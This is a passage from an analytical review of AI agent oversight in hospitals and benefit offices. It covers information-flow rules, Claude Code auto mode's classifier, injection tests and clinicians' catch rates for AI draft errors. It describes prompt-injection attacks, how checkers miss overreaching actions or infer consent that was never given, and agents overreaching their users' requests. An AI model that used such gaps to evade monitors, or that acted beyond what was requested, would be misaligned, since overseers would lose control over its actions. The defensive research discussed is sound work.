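| It opens the list without endorsement | Ten approvals, for the prescriptions, the referral and the instructions; the summary may go out if the family doctor is allowed to read everything in it | The doctor sees the prescription, and can catch the error if she checks the pharmacy's record |
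| The doctor endorses the list before the agent opens it | One endorsement | The prescription passes the rules, and nobody sees it again unless she checked that line before endorsing |
| It keeps the list hidden and copies it into the summary | None, but the agent can't use the list to decide what to prescribe | The family doctor receives the outdated line |
| It keeps the list hidden and asks the quarantined model whether the list names a blood thinner | None, if the hospital's policy accepts yes-or-no answers | The agent can send the case to a pharmacist |

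If each of 50 patients a day has one outside list, endorsement replaces 500 approvals with 50 decisions. This saves the doctor work if each decision only requires checking that the list belongs to the patient and contains nothing addressed to the agent, which may take only a glance.

The saving mostly disappears if her endorsement also means that the list is correct. She then has to check every line against the pharmacy's record, and 50 lists of eight medicines contain 400 lines, as many as the prescriptions she would otherwise have read. The two meanings hardly differ in the to-do example, because the user can tell at once whether she wants the ten things done, but they do differ for a medication list, which consists of claims about the past even though it looks like a set of instructions.

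*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines endorsement as treating selected untrusted data as trusted "for a defined purpose". Under this definition, a doctor could endorse the list only as a record of what the clinic had prescribed. The agent could then read it and compare it with other records, but would still need her approval to place prescriptions from it. This gives up most of the work saved on prescriptions, though she would no longer have to approve the referral and the instructions one by one.

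Benefit claims leave less room to reduce human review. An income certificate is meant to determine the decision, so nearly every award or refusal depends on something the applicant supplied. The office can endorse each certificate or approve each decision, but it can't plan to avoid the document, as Prudentia does with a forum post. Similarly, many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of the resulting payments and account changes. Costa and colleagues regard these task failures as intended.

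### Review triggered by severity and by untrusted data

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) directly compared approval of severe actions with review of actions that follow untrusted data. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools, and rated the harm of each consequential tool from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing an industrial control setting. They gave sending out confidential data a score of 10. The strongest rule layer they tested gave the agent only the permissions each task needed and restricted where confidential data could go.

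The simulated reviewer was programmed to stop 90% of bad actions when fresh and a smaller share as requests piled up, and to wrongly reject 2% of good ones. In the hardest test, a fully compromised model tried every attack in the collection.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Average harm out of 10 | Requests to the reviewer per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 23.1% | 0.69 | 0 |
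| Rules, plus approval for actions rated 8 or more | 23.1% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Rules, plus approval for actions rated 8 or more, and for those rated 3 or more once the agent has read untrusted data | 8.7% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| The same two kinds of approval without rules | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |

Requiring a person to approve severe actions added nothing, because the rules had already blocked every severe action the attacker wanted. The actions that got past the rules were minor by the study's scale, such as writing a false report to a file that the agent was allowed to write. Human review triggered by untrusted data caught most of these, but reviewers failed completely when there were no rules.

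This is the best evidence for combining fixed rules with review of the exceptions, but it depends heavily on how harm is rated. The harm figures are almost exactly the success rates multiplied by three, the score for writing a file. Aljumaily and colleagues rate the tool used, so a false report scores 3 whatever its content. A hospital would be unlikely to give a false discharge summary a 3. If it gave one a 9, requiring approval for severe actions would also have sent these reports to a person, and the difference between the two kinds of review would mostly disappear.

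The workload figure is probably too low for a hospital as well. The simulation assumed that the agent met untrusted content in 40% of ordinary tasks, but nearly every patient being discharged has a record from outside the hospital.

Human approval of severe actions took time and caught nothing, but it mattered when other safeguards failed. When the simulation reserved that approval for actions rated 10 and kept the review of untrusted data, requests fell by about a third and harm stayed about the same. But with a weaker set of rules and failed labels, the same change raised the share of attacks ending in a severe action from 1.7% to 7.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that each safeguard should still work when another breaks. An office confident in its rules therefore has some reason to keep human approval for its most severe actions.

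Part of the study used real models, without human review or tracking of untrusted data. Under the strongest rules, two small open models, both versions of Qwen2.5, proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, and the attacker succeeded in 1.3% and 7.7%. Every success came from one task, in which the agent wrote a false report about a pressure reading. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would comply, but the type of attack that succeeded matters because no stronger rule of this kind would have stopped it.

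### Rules can't tell whether a fact is true

Labels don't help with outdated facts, because an old medication list and an accurate one from the same clinic carry the same labels. Restricting the quarantined model's answers doesn't help much either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a system that extracts years of experience from each CV as a number. A number can't carry a command to the planning model, but text in the CV can still make the quarantined model report too many years. An applicant's income could be misreported in the same way.

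*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) therefore treats sound judgement as a separate requirement from control over data. In its example, an agent evaluates a submitted research paper, and text planted in the submission can bias the verdict even though the agent does only what the user asked and sends nothing to the wrong place. Under this requirement, a decision should depend only on the parts of a document relevant to the task. That would exclude a hidden sentence praising the submission but not the blood thinner, because an entry in a medication list is clearly relevant to discharge.

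Even an action that the rules count as trusted can rest on poor reasoning. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's untrusted description but left the amount and date visible. The planning model treated a large payment as suspicious without looking at the description, and changed the password. The rules allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision, even though the description was the most useful evidence. A discharge agent could likewise remain fully trusted by never reading the outside clinic's letter, and so miss an allergy mentioned in it.

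Kolluri and colleagues accept the general point, writing that information-flow control can replace human review for security purposes only and does not protect against a model's inventions or misunderstandings. The main defence of fixed rules is therefore the division of labour. Software is good at tracing where an action came from and isn't subject to approval fatigue, so people should leave that job to it and spend the time checking whether the facts are right. Labels can help them by showing which lines of a draft came from outside.

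This is a good answer, but it limits what we can conclude from the AgentDojo figures. A doctor who no longer approves actions for security reasons still has to read the eight prescriptions for medical reasons. The fall from 52 interventions to 7 measures how much security review the software can take over, not how much less a hospital would need its doctors.

### Wrong labels and missing rules

Someone has to decide which sources are trusted. Costa and colleagues labelled a field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This kept the experiment clean, but it relied on knowing in advance where every attack would come from, which a hospital can't know. A hospital can easily label every outside source untrusted, but a nurse may have retyped an outside clinic's list into the hospital's own record last year. The software would then treat the list as trusted,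 and no later check would reveal where it came from.

Labelling too much data as untrusted brings back the review load that the rules were meant to remove, because each unnecessary label can create an unnecessary request to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed eight papers on labelling and found that when labels follow data through every operation, they commonly spread to data that doesn't need them.

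Missing rules caused much more harm than missing labels in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation. When tracking of untrusted data failed completely, average harm rose only to 0.69, the same as with the rules alone. When one rule in five was missing, harm was 1.62 without a reviewer and 0.80 with review of untrusted data. With two in five missing, the figures were 3.21 and 2.17. Even these results may overstate how well the approach works, because the complete set of rules exactly matched the study's own definition of an authorised action, and no hospital will write rules that complete.

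*APPA* (2026) offers a partial reply. Its system accepts tools that nobody has fully labelled yet, so an organisation can start with its most dangerous ones and add the rest over time. Designers can also require someone with authority to sign off before a particular tool runs. A hospital could label its prescribing and messaging tools first and require a doctor's approval for any consequential tool without a tested policy. Doctors would still have to approve individual actions, which the rules were supposed to make rarer, but for fewer tools as more policies are tested.

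Labels also protect secrets imperfectly. Costa and colleagues guarantee that FIDES won't copy protected data to the wrong reader, but someone who can observe the agent's actions may still infer private information from them. An appointment request to a cancer clinic reveals a good deal about the patient even if the message is blank. They argue that preventing such inferences would mean blocking most outside communication once the agent had read anything private.

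### What the endorsing reviewer sees

A doctor who wrongly endorses a document does more damage than one who wrongly approves a single action, such as a prescription, because the software then treats everything in the document as trusted and stops asking her about the actions that follow. In the to-do example, endorsement saves nine decisions, each of which would have been a later chance to notice a problem.

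A reviewer may also endorse a document without seeing all the text that the model receives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise this concern about a medical chatbot that passes a patient's description of her symptoms to a doctor. They say the doctor would probably recognise an openly malicious message but might not see a hidden one.

Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work. They note that fixed rules, not the model, determine when a person must decide, and that the request could display labels and origins that an attacker can't alter. A sensible design would also show the reviewer the extracted text that the model will receive, next to the page as it normally appears, with any differences marked. The application should then give the model exactly that stored text. This is practical for a one-page medication list. But nobody will read the extracted text of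 a 200-page file from another hospital, so the agent would do better to keep the file hidden and ask the reviewer to endorse the two or three passages it needs.

The agent's answers to its own user also need checking. FIDES treats them as harmless, on the grounds that nothing happens until somebody acts. As a result, in the password example from Prudentia's tests, the agent showed the user a reset link from an untrusted email without any check. A hospital can't treat a draft discharge summary that way, because the doctor will sign it and others will rely on it. SPA applies its rules to what the agent displays as well as to its tool calls. At discharge, this could keep an outside clinic's entry from appearing in the draft as if it were the hospital's own.

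## The case for automated checks on single actions and people on plans and audits

Fixed rules can check where an action came from, but not whether the user wanted it. A person can often judge that, if she reads the request. Supporters of automated checks doubt that she will, so they would have a second model review each routine action before it runs. People would write that model's policy, approve plans, handle exceptions and audit a sample of finished work.

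*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, supports the doubt. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review. The answers are self-reported and don't show how many bad actions got through, but they suggest that reviewing finished work carefully doesn't make someone review requests to approve actions with the same care.

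Plans seem to get more attention than single requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't always mean they caught a mistake. But a plan shows related steps together, so a doctor who reads "restart the blood thinner" next to "surgery on Thursday" can see a conflict that would be easy to miss in two separate requests.

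In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes, and normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and leave the remaining actions to the automated checker, approve it and review each edit herself, or send it back. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' design, the agent fixes its plan before opening any untrusted document. Claude Code's agent plans after reading, so an outdated medication list or an injected instruction may already have shaped the plan.

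### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode is the most developed example of this position. Anthropic released it as a research preview in March 2026 and, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a safer alternative to turning off all permission requests. In August it became the default for new sessions on several plans. The current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan in recent versions.

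Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies any rules the user or her organisation has written to allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project folder, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, including commands and calls to outside services, go to the checker, a separate model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

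The checker sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the documents the agent has read, which keeps injected text away from it. If text in a letter causes the agent to try to send a password file to a stranger, the checker sees only that the agent is trying to send the file and that the user never asked for this. A separate scanner reads incoming text and warns the agent if a passage looks like an attempt to take control of it.

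The checker works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions from its staff's sessions, 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
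|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage cuts false stops to one in 250 but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on few cases and represents only about nine misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

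### What people still decide

People set the checker's policy in advance. Anthropic divides the blocking rules into hard ones, which apply whatever the user says, and soft ones, which the user can override by asking for that exact action. The built-in hard rule covers sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The soft rules cover actions such as releasing software to customers and deleting stored data in bulk. Organisations can add rules of both kinds and list the destinations they trust.

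Even a hard rule is a plain-language description that a model interprets, so it isn't a guarantee. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that Claude Code applies before the checker runs. A similar rule can send chosen actions to a person every time. A hospital that built its discharge agent this way could put such a rule on the prescribing tool and leave routine messages to the checker.

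When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route, so a false stop usually leads to a retry and takes nobody's time. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A discharge agent that behaved like this overnight could finish a patient's paperwork without a referral that the checker had wrongly blocked.

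Claude Code keeps a list of blocked actions for the user to inspect. An audit has to sample the allowed actions as well, because those include everything the checker missed.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real use compares auto mode with manual approval in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

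Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, rated 7 or higher, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm. Suppose each mode produced ten harmful sessions in the same amount of use. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented no harm. That could happen if, say, the systems still flagged sessions in which the checker had blocked an attempt. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who switched to auto mode may have done different work.

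The grader is also a model, and it may share the checker's most common mistake, which is to infer consent that the user did not give. It had to make much the same judgement when it rated how explicitly the user had asked. If it makes the same mistake, it will record some of the checker's misses as requested actions and leave them out of the 2.4%.

The manual sessions didn't test careful approval either, because nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without an approval request. Many of those rules covered almost any command. Auto mode sets aside the broadest rules, so some of its advantage may come from restoring a check that users had removed. An organisation could also restore that check by forbidding such rules.

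The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode does no worse than manual approval as developers practise it. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a design that avoids selection bias, and the checker stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

### The injection test of July 2026

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure how well current models resist injected instructions. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

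| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models without auto mode's checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude results reflect the models more than the checker. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The OpenAI results are better evidence for automated review, since the reviewer coincided with a fall of more than two thirds in successful attacks. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

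A score of zero also leaves some uncertainty. Running one scenario ten times is less informative than running ten different ones, and with no successes in 72 scenarios, attacks could still work in about 4% of similar scenarios. The testers tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the model the hospital runs.

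Anthropic gains from both findings. Auto mode makes its product more convenient, and the company says business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. Its models also did better than a competitor's in the injection test. The results may still be right, but tests by people with less at stake deserve more weight.

### What outside testers found

Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. The zero in the July test therefore holds only for those 72 scenarios, not for everything an attacker might try, though we can't infer from one strong attack how often ordinary attacks succeed.

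Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic improved the checker, mainly by telling it more about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the old and new attacks, the checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative independent test of auto mode. The researchers ran it in Anthropic's own software but used other companies' models for both the agent and the checker, so they tested the design more than the product. Under auto mode, harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 coding tasks that each carried a specific danger, and in 62.7% of 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. With no approval step, the same agent model in the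 researchers' own software caused harm in 19.7% and 71.6% of these tasks, respectively.

Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the limited information available to the checker. The same cleanup command can delete only temporary files in one project folder and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file it calls. A checker that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

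Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the checker a report of what changed. If the checker rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in checker inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. In the researchers' own software, Caper blocked 1% of harmless commands on the second set, while the same checker without the report blocked 62%.

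This suggests that giving a checker better evidence helps more than making it stricter. A prescribing system could similarly work out the patient's new medication list and any drug interactions before an order reaches the pharmacy. It would still miss the outdated blood thinner unless it checked the pharmacy's record. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper, and they recommend keeping human review for high-stakes actions.

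### Oversight by institutions

If people are poor at checking single decisions, requiring them to do it may do harm as well as waste time. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't provide the oversight they require. As a result, he argues, the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable, because a person appears to be in charge, and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm the system causes.

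A benefit office might, for instance, buy an agent that often misreads income certificates. The office could tell critics that a caseworker signs every refusal. If she has two minutes per case and rarely finds the errors, her signature protects the office more than the claimant.

Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Second, the public must be able to review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. For the benefit office, the evidence might be a trial in which caseworkers review drafts with known errors. If the caseworkers caught few of the errors, the office would have to change the review or drop the agent.

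This goes well beyond auto mode, where the vendor and its customers set the policy and nobody consults the people affected. It also counts against any claim that automated checks are acceptable simply because human ones fail. An agency following Green would need evidence that the checker works on benefit claims, not just on coding.

The trials and public review he proposes take time, and a small office may lack the staff to run them. Approving the whole system also doesn't help a claimant whose certificate the agent later misreads, so she still needs a way to get the decision on her claim corrected.

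### Where coding differs from medicine and benefits

Auto mode depends on features of software work that hospitals and benefit offices often lack. Its checker skips edits inside a project folder, partly because developers can compare versions and restore an old one. The closest equivalent in hospital discharge is medicine reconciliation, which the checker would also skip, even though every later step depends on it.

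Dangerous actions also look different in a hospital. Mass deletion is suspicious in almost any project, so Anthropic can write a general rule about it. An order for a common blood thinner at a normal dose looks routine, and whether it is dangerous depends on the patient's records. The checker doesn't see those records, because the design that protects it from injected text also keeps them out. Anthropic lets an organisation's software attach notes to a tool's results for the checker to read. A hospital could use these notes to supply the pharmacy's dispensing record, but it would then be building and testing its own medical safety system.

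The user's intent is also less helpful. A developer can name the exact change she wants, but a doctor who asks an agent to prepare a discharge hasn't named the eight drugs to prescribe. A strict checker would block each prescription until the doctor named the drug, so she would be back to approving every action. A lenient checker would treat her general request as permission, which is the mistake auto mode's checker already makes most often.

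An audit can't make up for this if the harm is already done. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. On the tasks where hidden tools damaged files, 35.3% ended in harm, about half the rate without any approval. On the broader set, 21.2% ended in harm, no better than without approval, which the researchers attribute to leaked credentials that couldn't be taken back. The agent was reviewing its own work, and a human auditor might notice more, but she couldn't take back a leaked password or a dose that a patient had already swallowed.

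Anthropic's own advice reflects these limits. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, and states in its documentation that auto mode doesn't replace review of sensitive operations. In organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise. Prescriptions and benefit refusals are more like changes to a live system than edits in a project folder. A hospital that followed the advice could leave acknowledgements and routine messages to the checker, but its doctors would still have to review every prescription.

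## Medical discharge: what clinicians catch in AI drafts and which steps need sign-off

Sending every prescription to a doctor protects patients only if the doctor notices the wrong ones. She has advantages over a developer who approves commands, since she knows medicine and can open the patient's record. But most hospital studies of AI measure how good the drafts are, which reveals little about how well doctors review them. To measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer stops, researchers have to know where the errors are before the review starts.

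### How good the drafts are

In a pilot published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, Stanford Health Care tried AI drafts of discharge summaries on one inpatient unit for ten weeks. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that summarised each patient's stay every night, cross-checked the summary against the notes and added citations. Eleven hospital doctors received the drafts by email and could ignore them. The doctors used the drafts in 57% of 384 discharges.

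The doctors gave safety feedback on 100 drafts and judged that 88 had no potential for harm even if left unedited. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators judged that it posed no risk. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the errors as rare, which is fair for invented content but not for omissions.

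These figures count only the errors that the doctors noticed. The researchers describe the omissions as identifiable during physician review, but any omission the doctors missed could not have been counted. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that most drafts look harmless to the doctors who use them, but it doesn't measure what share of errors those doctors catch.

The doctors also misjudged how much time they saved. Nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which is small enough to be chance. Average exhaustion scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20, so the drafts may have made the work feel lighter without making it much shorter. If doctors' impressions of the time saved are this far off, a hospital shouldn't rely on their impressions of how carefully they check the drafts.

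*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. A doctor wrote one summary in each pair and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other, with editing switched off so that raters saw the model's text unchanged. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which summary was the model's. The total scores were equal, but both raters would have trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's, which were more concise but less complete. About one in seven AI summaries therefore failed to win both raters' trust. A reviewer's job is to catch these summaries, but the study can't show whether she would, because it tested only unedited drafts.

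Where the errors occur also matters. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits, and only 33% of the summaries were free of errors. Invented details were most common in the plan and in a section for other events, and they included 11 cases of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged. GPT-4 is an old model, and its error rate is no guide to current ones. But a discharge agent would turn the plan into referrals and prescriptions. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a system, developed at Imperial College and tested on nine hospital stays, that drafts the plan too.

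Doctors' own summaries also contain errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of simulated primary-care records and 12 in clinicians' summaries of the same records. One AI summary stated that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's blood sugar was getting worse. The full record showed that the patient had tolerated the starting dose and that the repeat blood test had not yet happened. Because the stated reason was plausible, a reviewer would have to check the record to catch the error.

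### How many errors doctors catch

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues directly measured how often doctors catch errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the errors, and on average the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor caught all four.

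Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelt medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, for a stomach bug. Only five doctors flagged the last error. Between 35% and 45% of doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least one in five must have edited the draft without correcting the error.

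The study was small, with twenty doctors and four errors, and it tested replies to messages, a different task from discharging a patient. Still, all of the reviewers were experts, and the errors involved their everyday work. Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts.

Having the source in front of them doesn't protect experts either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, even though they could see the image that contradicted the suggestion.

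*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on discharge documents, from a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency doctors wrote notes for 50 past cases manually and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed the error, and the least experienced left it in.

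That result is encouraging, but with only six doctors and one error, the true catch rate could be anywhere between about 36% and 99%. The doctors had also written up the same patient themselves that day, so unlike a doctor who takes over a ward on Friday afternoon, they had their own account to compare with the draft.

On average, editing did little to improve the Korean notes. Blinded raters scored the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for completeness (4.34 against 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). Those differences disappeared when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case, so editing probably shortened the notes and left their accuracy about the same.

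#### Omissions

Song and colleagues found omissions in six drafts. Of 36 notes the doctors had written by hand, 21 left out the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items weren't important. It could also mean that doctors and the model overlook the same things, in which case review would catch fewer omissions. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if she doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons as the first. The audit checked whether doctors removed the invented content from the edited notes but not whether they restored the omissions, so it can't show which explanation is right.

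Other studies, collected in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), suggest that reviewers miss many omissions. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside the draft found 50.4% of omissions, which the paper treats as an optimistic upper bound. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words in reports found 61.8% on average, with individuals ranging from 42% to 92%, but a missing word is often easier to notice than a missing allergy because it leaves a visibly broken sentence. The best automated checkers in the paper's own tests caught between 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions, so using a second model to look for them wouldn't solve the problem.

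#### When review works

*For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors are probably easier to catch than a language model's, which don't stand out in a fluent draft. A misheard word often makes nonsense of the sentence, and the doctor knows what she has just said.

The doctors in Seoul also knew what the note should contain before they saw the draft, while the radiologists saw the machine's answer along with the image. This suggests that reviewers do better when they form their own answer first, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Telling clinicians to think harder doesn't seem to be enough. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people question their first diagnosis, failed to reduce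 errors.

Hospitals that already use AI drafts can't tell from their logs what share of errors clinicians catch. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, point out that a low edit rate may mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. They describe a pilot of AI consultation notes in which doctors typically changed 9% of the text, while 5.3% of the notes they evaluated had an error that could cause serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that those doctors evaluated only 356 of the 7,545 notes, and the edit rate doesn't show how many dangerous errors remained in the rest.

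A large time saving is just as ambiguous. In Seoul, the median note took 32 seconds with a draft and 69.5 without one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which found that fixing an AI reply may take longer than writing one. If careful correction is that slow, a hospital whose review times fall sharply should check whether doctors are still opening the record.

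### Injected instructions in medical models

Medical training makes some attacks easier to spot. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Injected instructions succeeded in 94.4% of trials. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide and other drugs contraindicated in pregnancy, they succeeded in 91.7%.

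Those rates are far higher than in the coding and web-page tests described earlier. However, the attacks were purpose-built, the models date from 2025 or before, and nobody reviewed the models' recommendations before they reached the patient. In a hospital, a doctor would almost certainly block a recommendation to give thalidomide to a pregnant woman, but would be less likely to block one for an ordinary blood thinner at an ordinary dose.

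Some injected instructions would never appear in a draft. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a request that makes a poorly secured system list every patient with HIV. A doctor signing the discharge summary would see nothing wrong with it, so only limits on what the agent can read and send would prevent the leak.

Scanned letters and images need the same protection as text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* raises the concern that hidden instructions can reach models that interpret medical images. A pharmacist can't be expected to inspect the pixels of a scanned medication list for hidden instructions, but she doesn't need to if she checks each medicine against the pharmacy's own record.

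### What hospitals learned from older checks

Hospitals have asked second people to check medicines for decades, and the results depend on how the check works.

Pharmacists' medication reconciliation is the most promising precedent. *Role of Pharmacist Counseling in Preventing Adverse Drug Events After Hospitalization* (Schnipper et al., 2006) reports a trial that randomly assigned 178 patients to ordinary discharge or to a pharmacist who compared their medicines before admission with the discharge orders, explained the regimen and telephoned a few days later. The pharmacists found unexplained discrepancies between the two lists for about half of their patients. After 30 days, 1% of patients in the pharmacist group had suffered preventable harm from a medicine, compared with 11% in the ordinary discharge group. The trial can't separate the effect of the list check from that of the phone call,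 and a 2018 Cochrane review by Redmond and colleagues found the wider evidence on reconciliation too weak to be sure of its effects on patients.

Double checks by nurses have a worse record. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports direct observation of nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the required double checks, but these were rarely independent, because the second nurse usually already knew the first one's answer. Such checks did not reduce errors compared with a single check. A doctor who reads an agent's finished medication list and then looks for confirmation is not checking independently either.

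When prescribing software interrupts clinicians too often, they override many of its alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts in the studies it reviewed. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that about half of the overrides it examined were appropriate, meaning that the alert hadn't justified a change. An AI agent's approval requests would appear on the same screen as these alerts, to doctors who have learned that dismissing a warning is often correct.

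### Responsibility without the means to check

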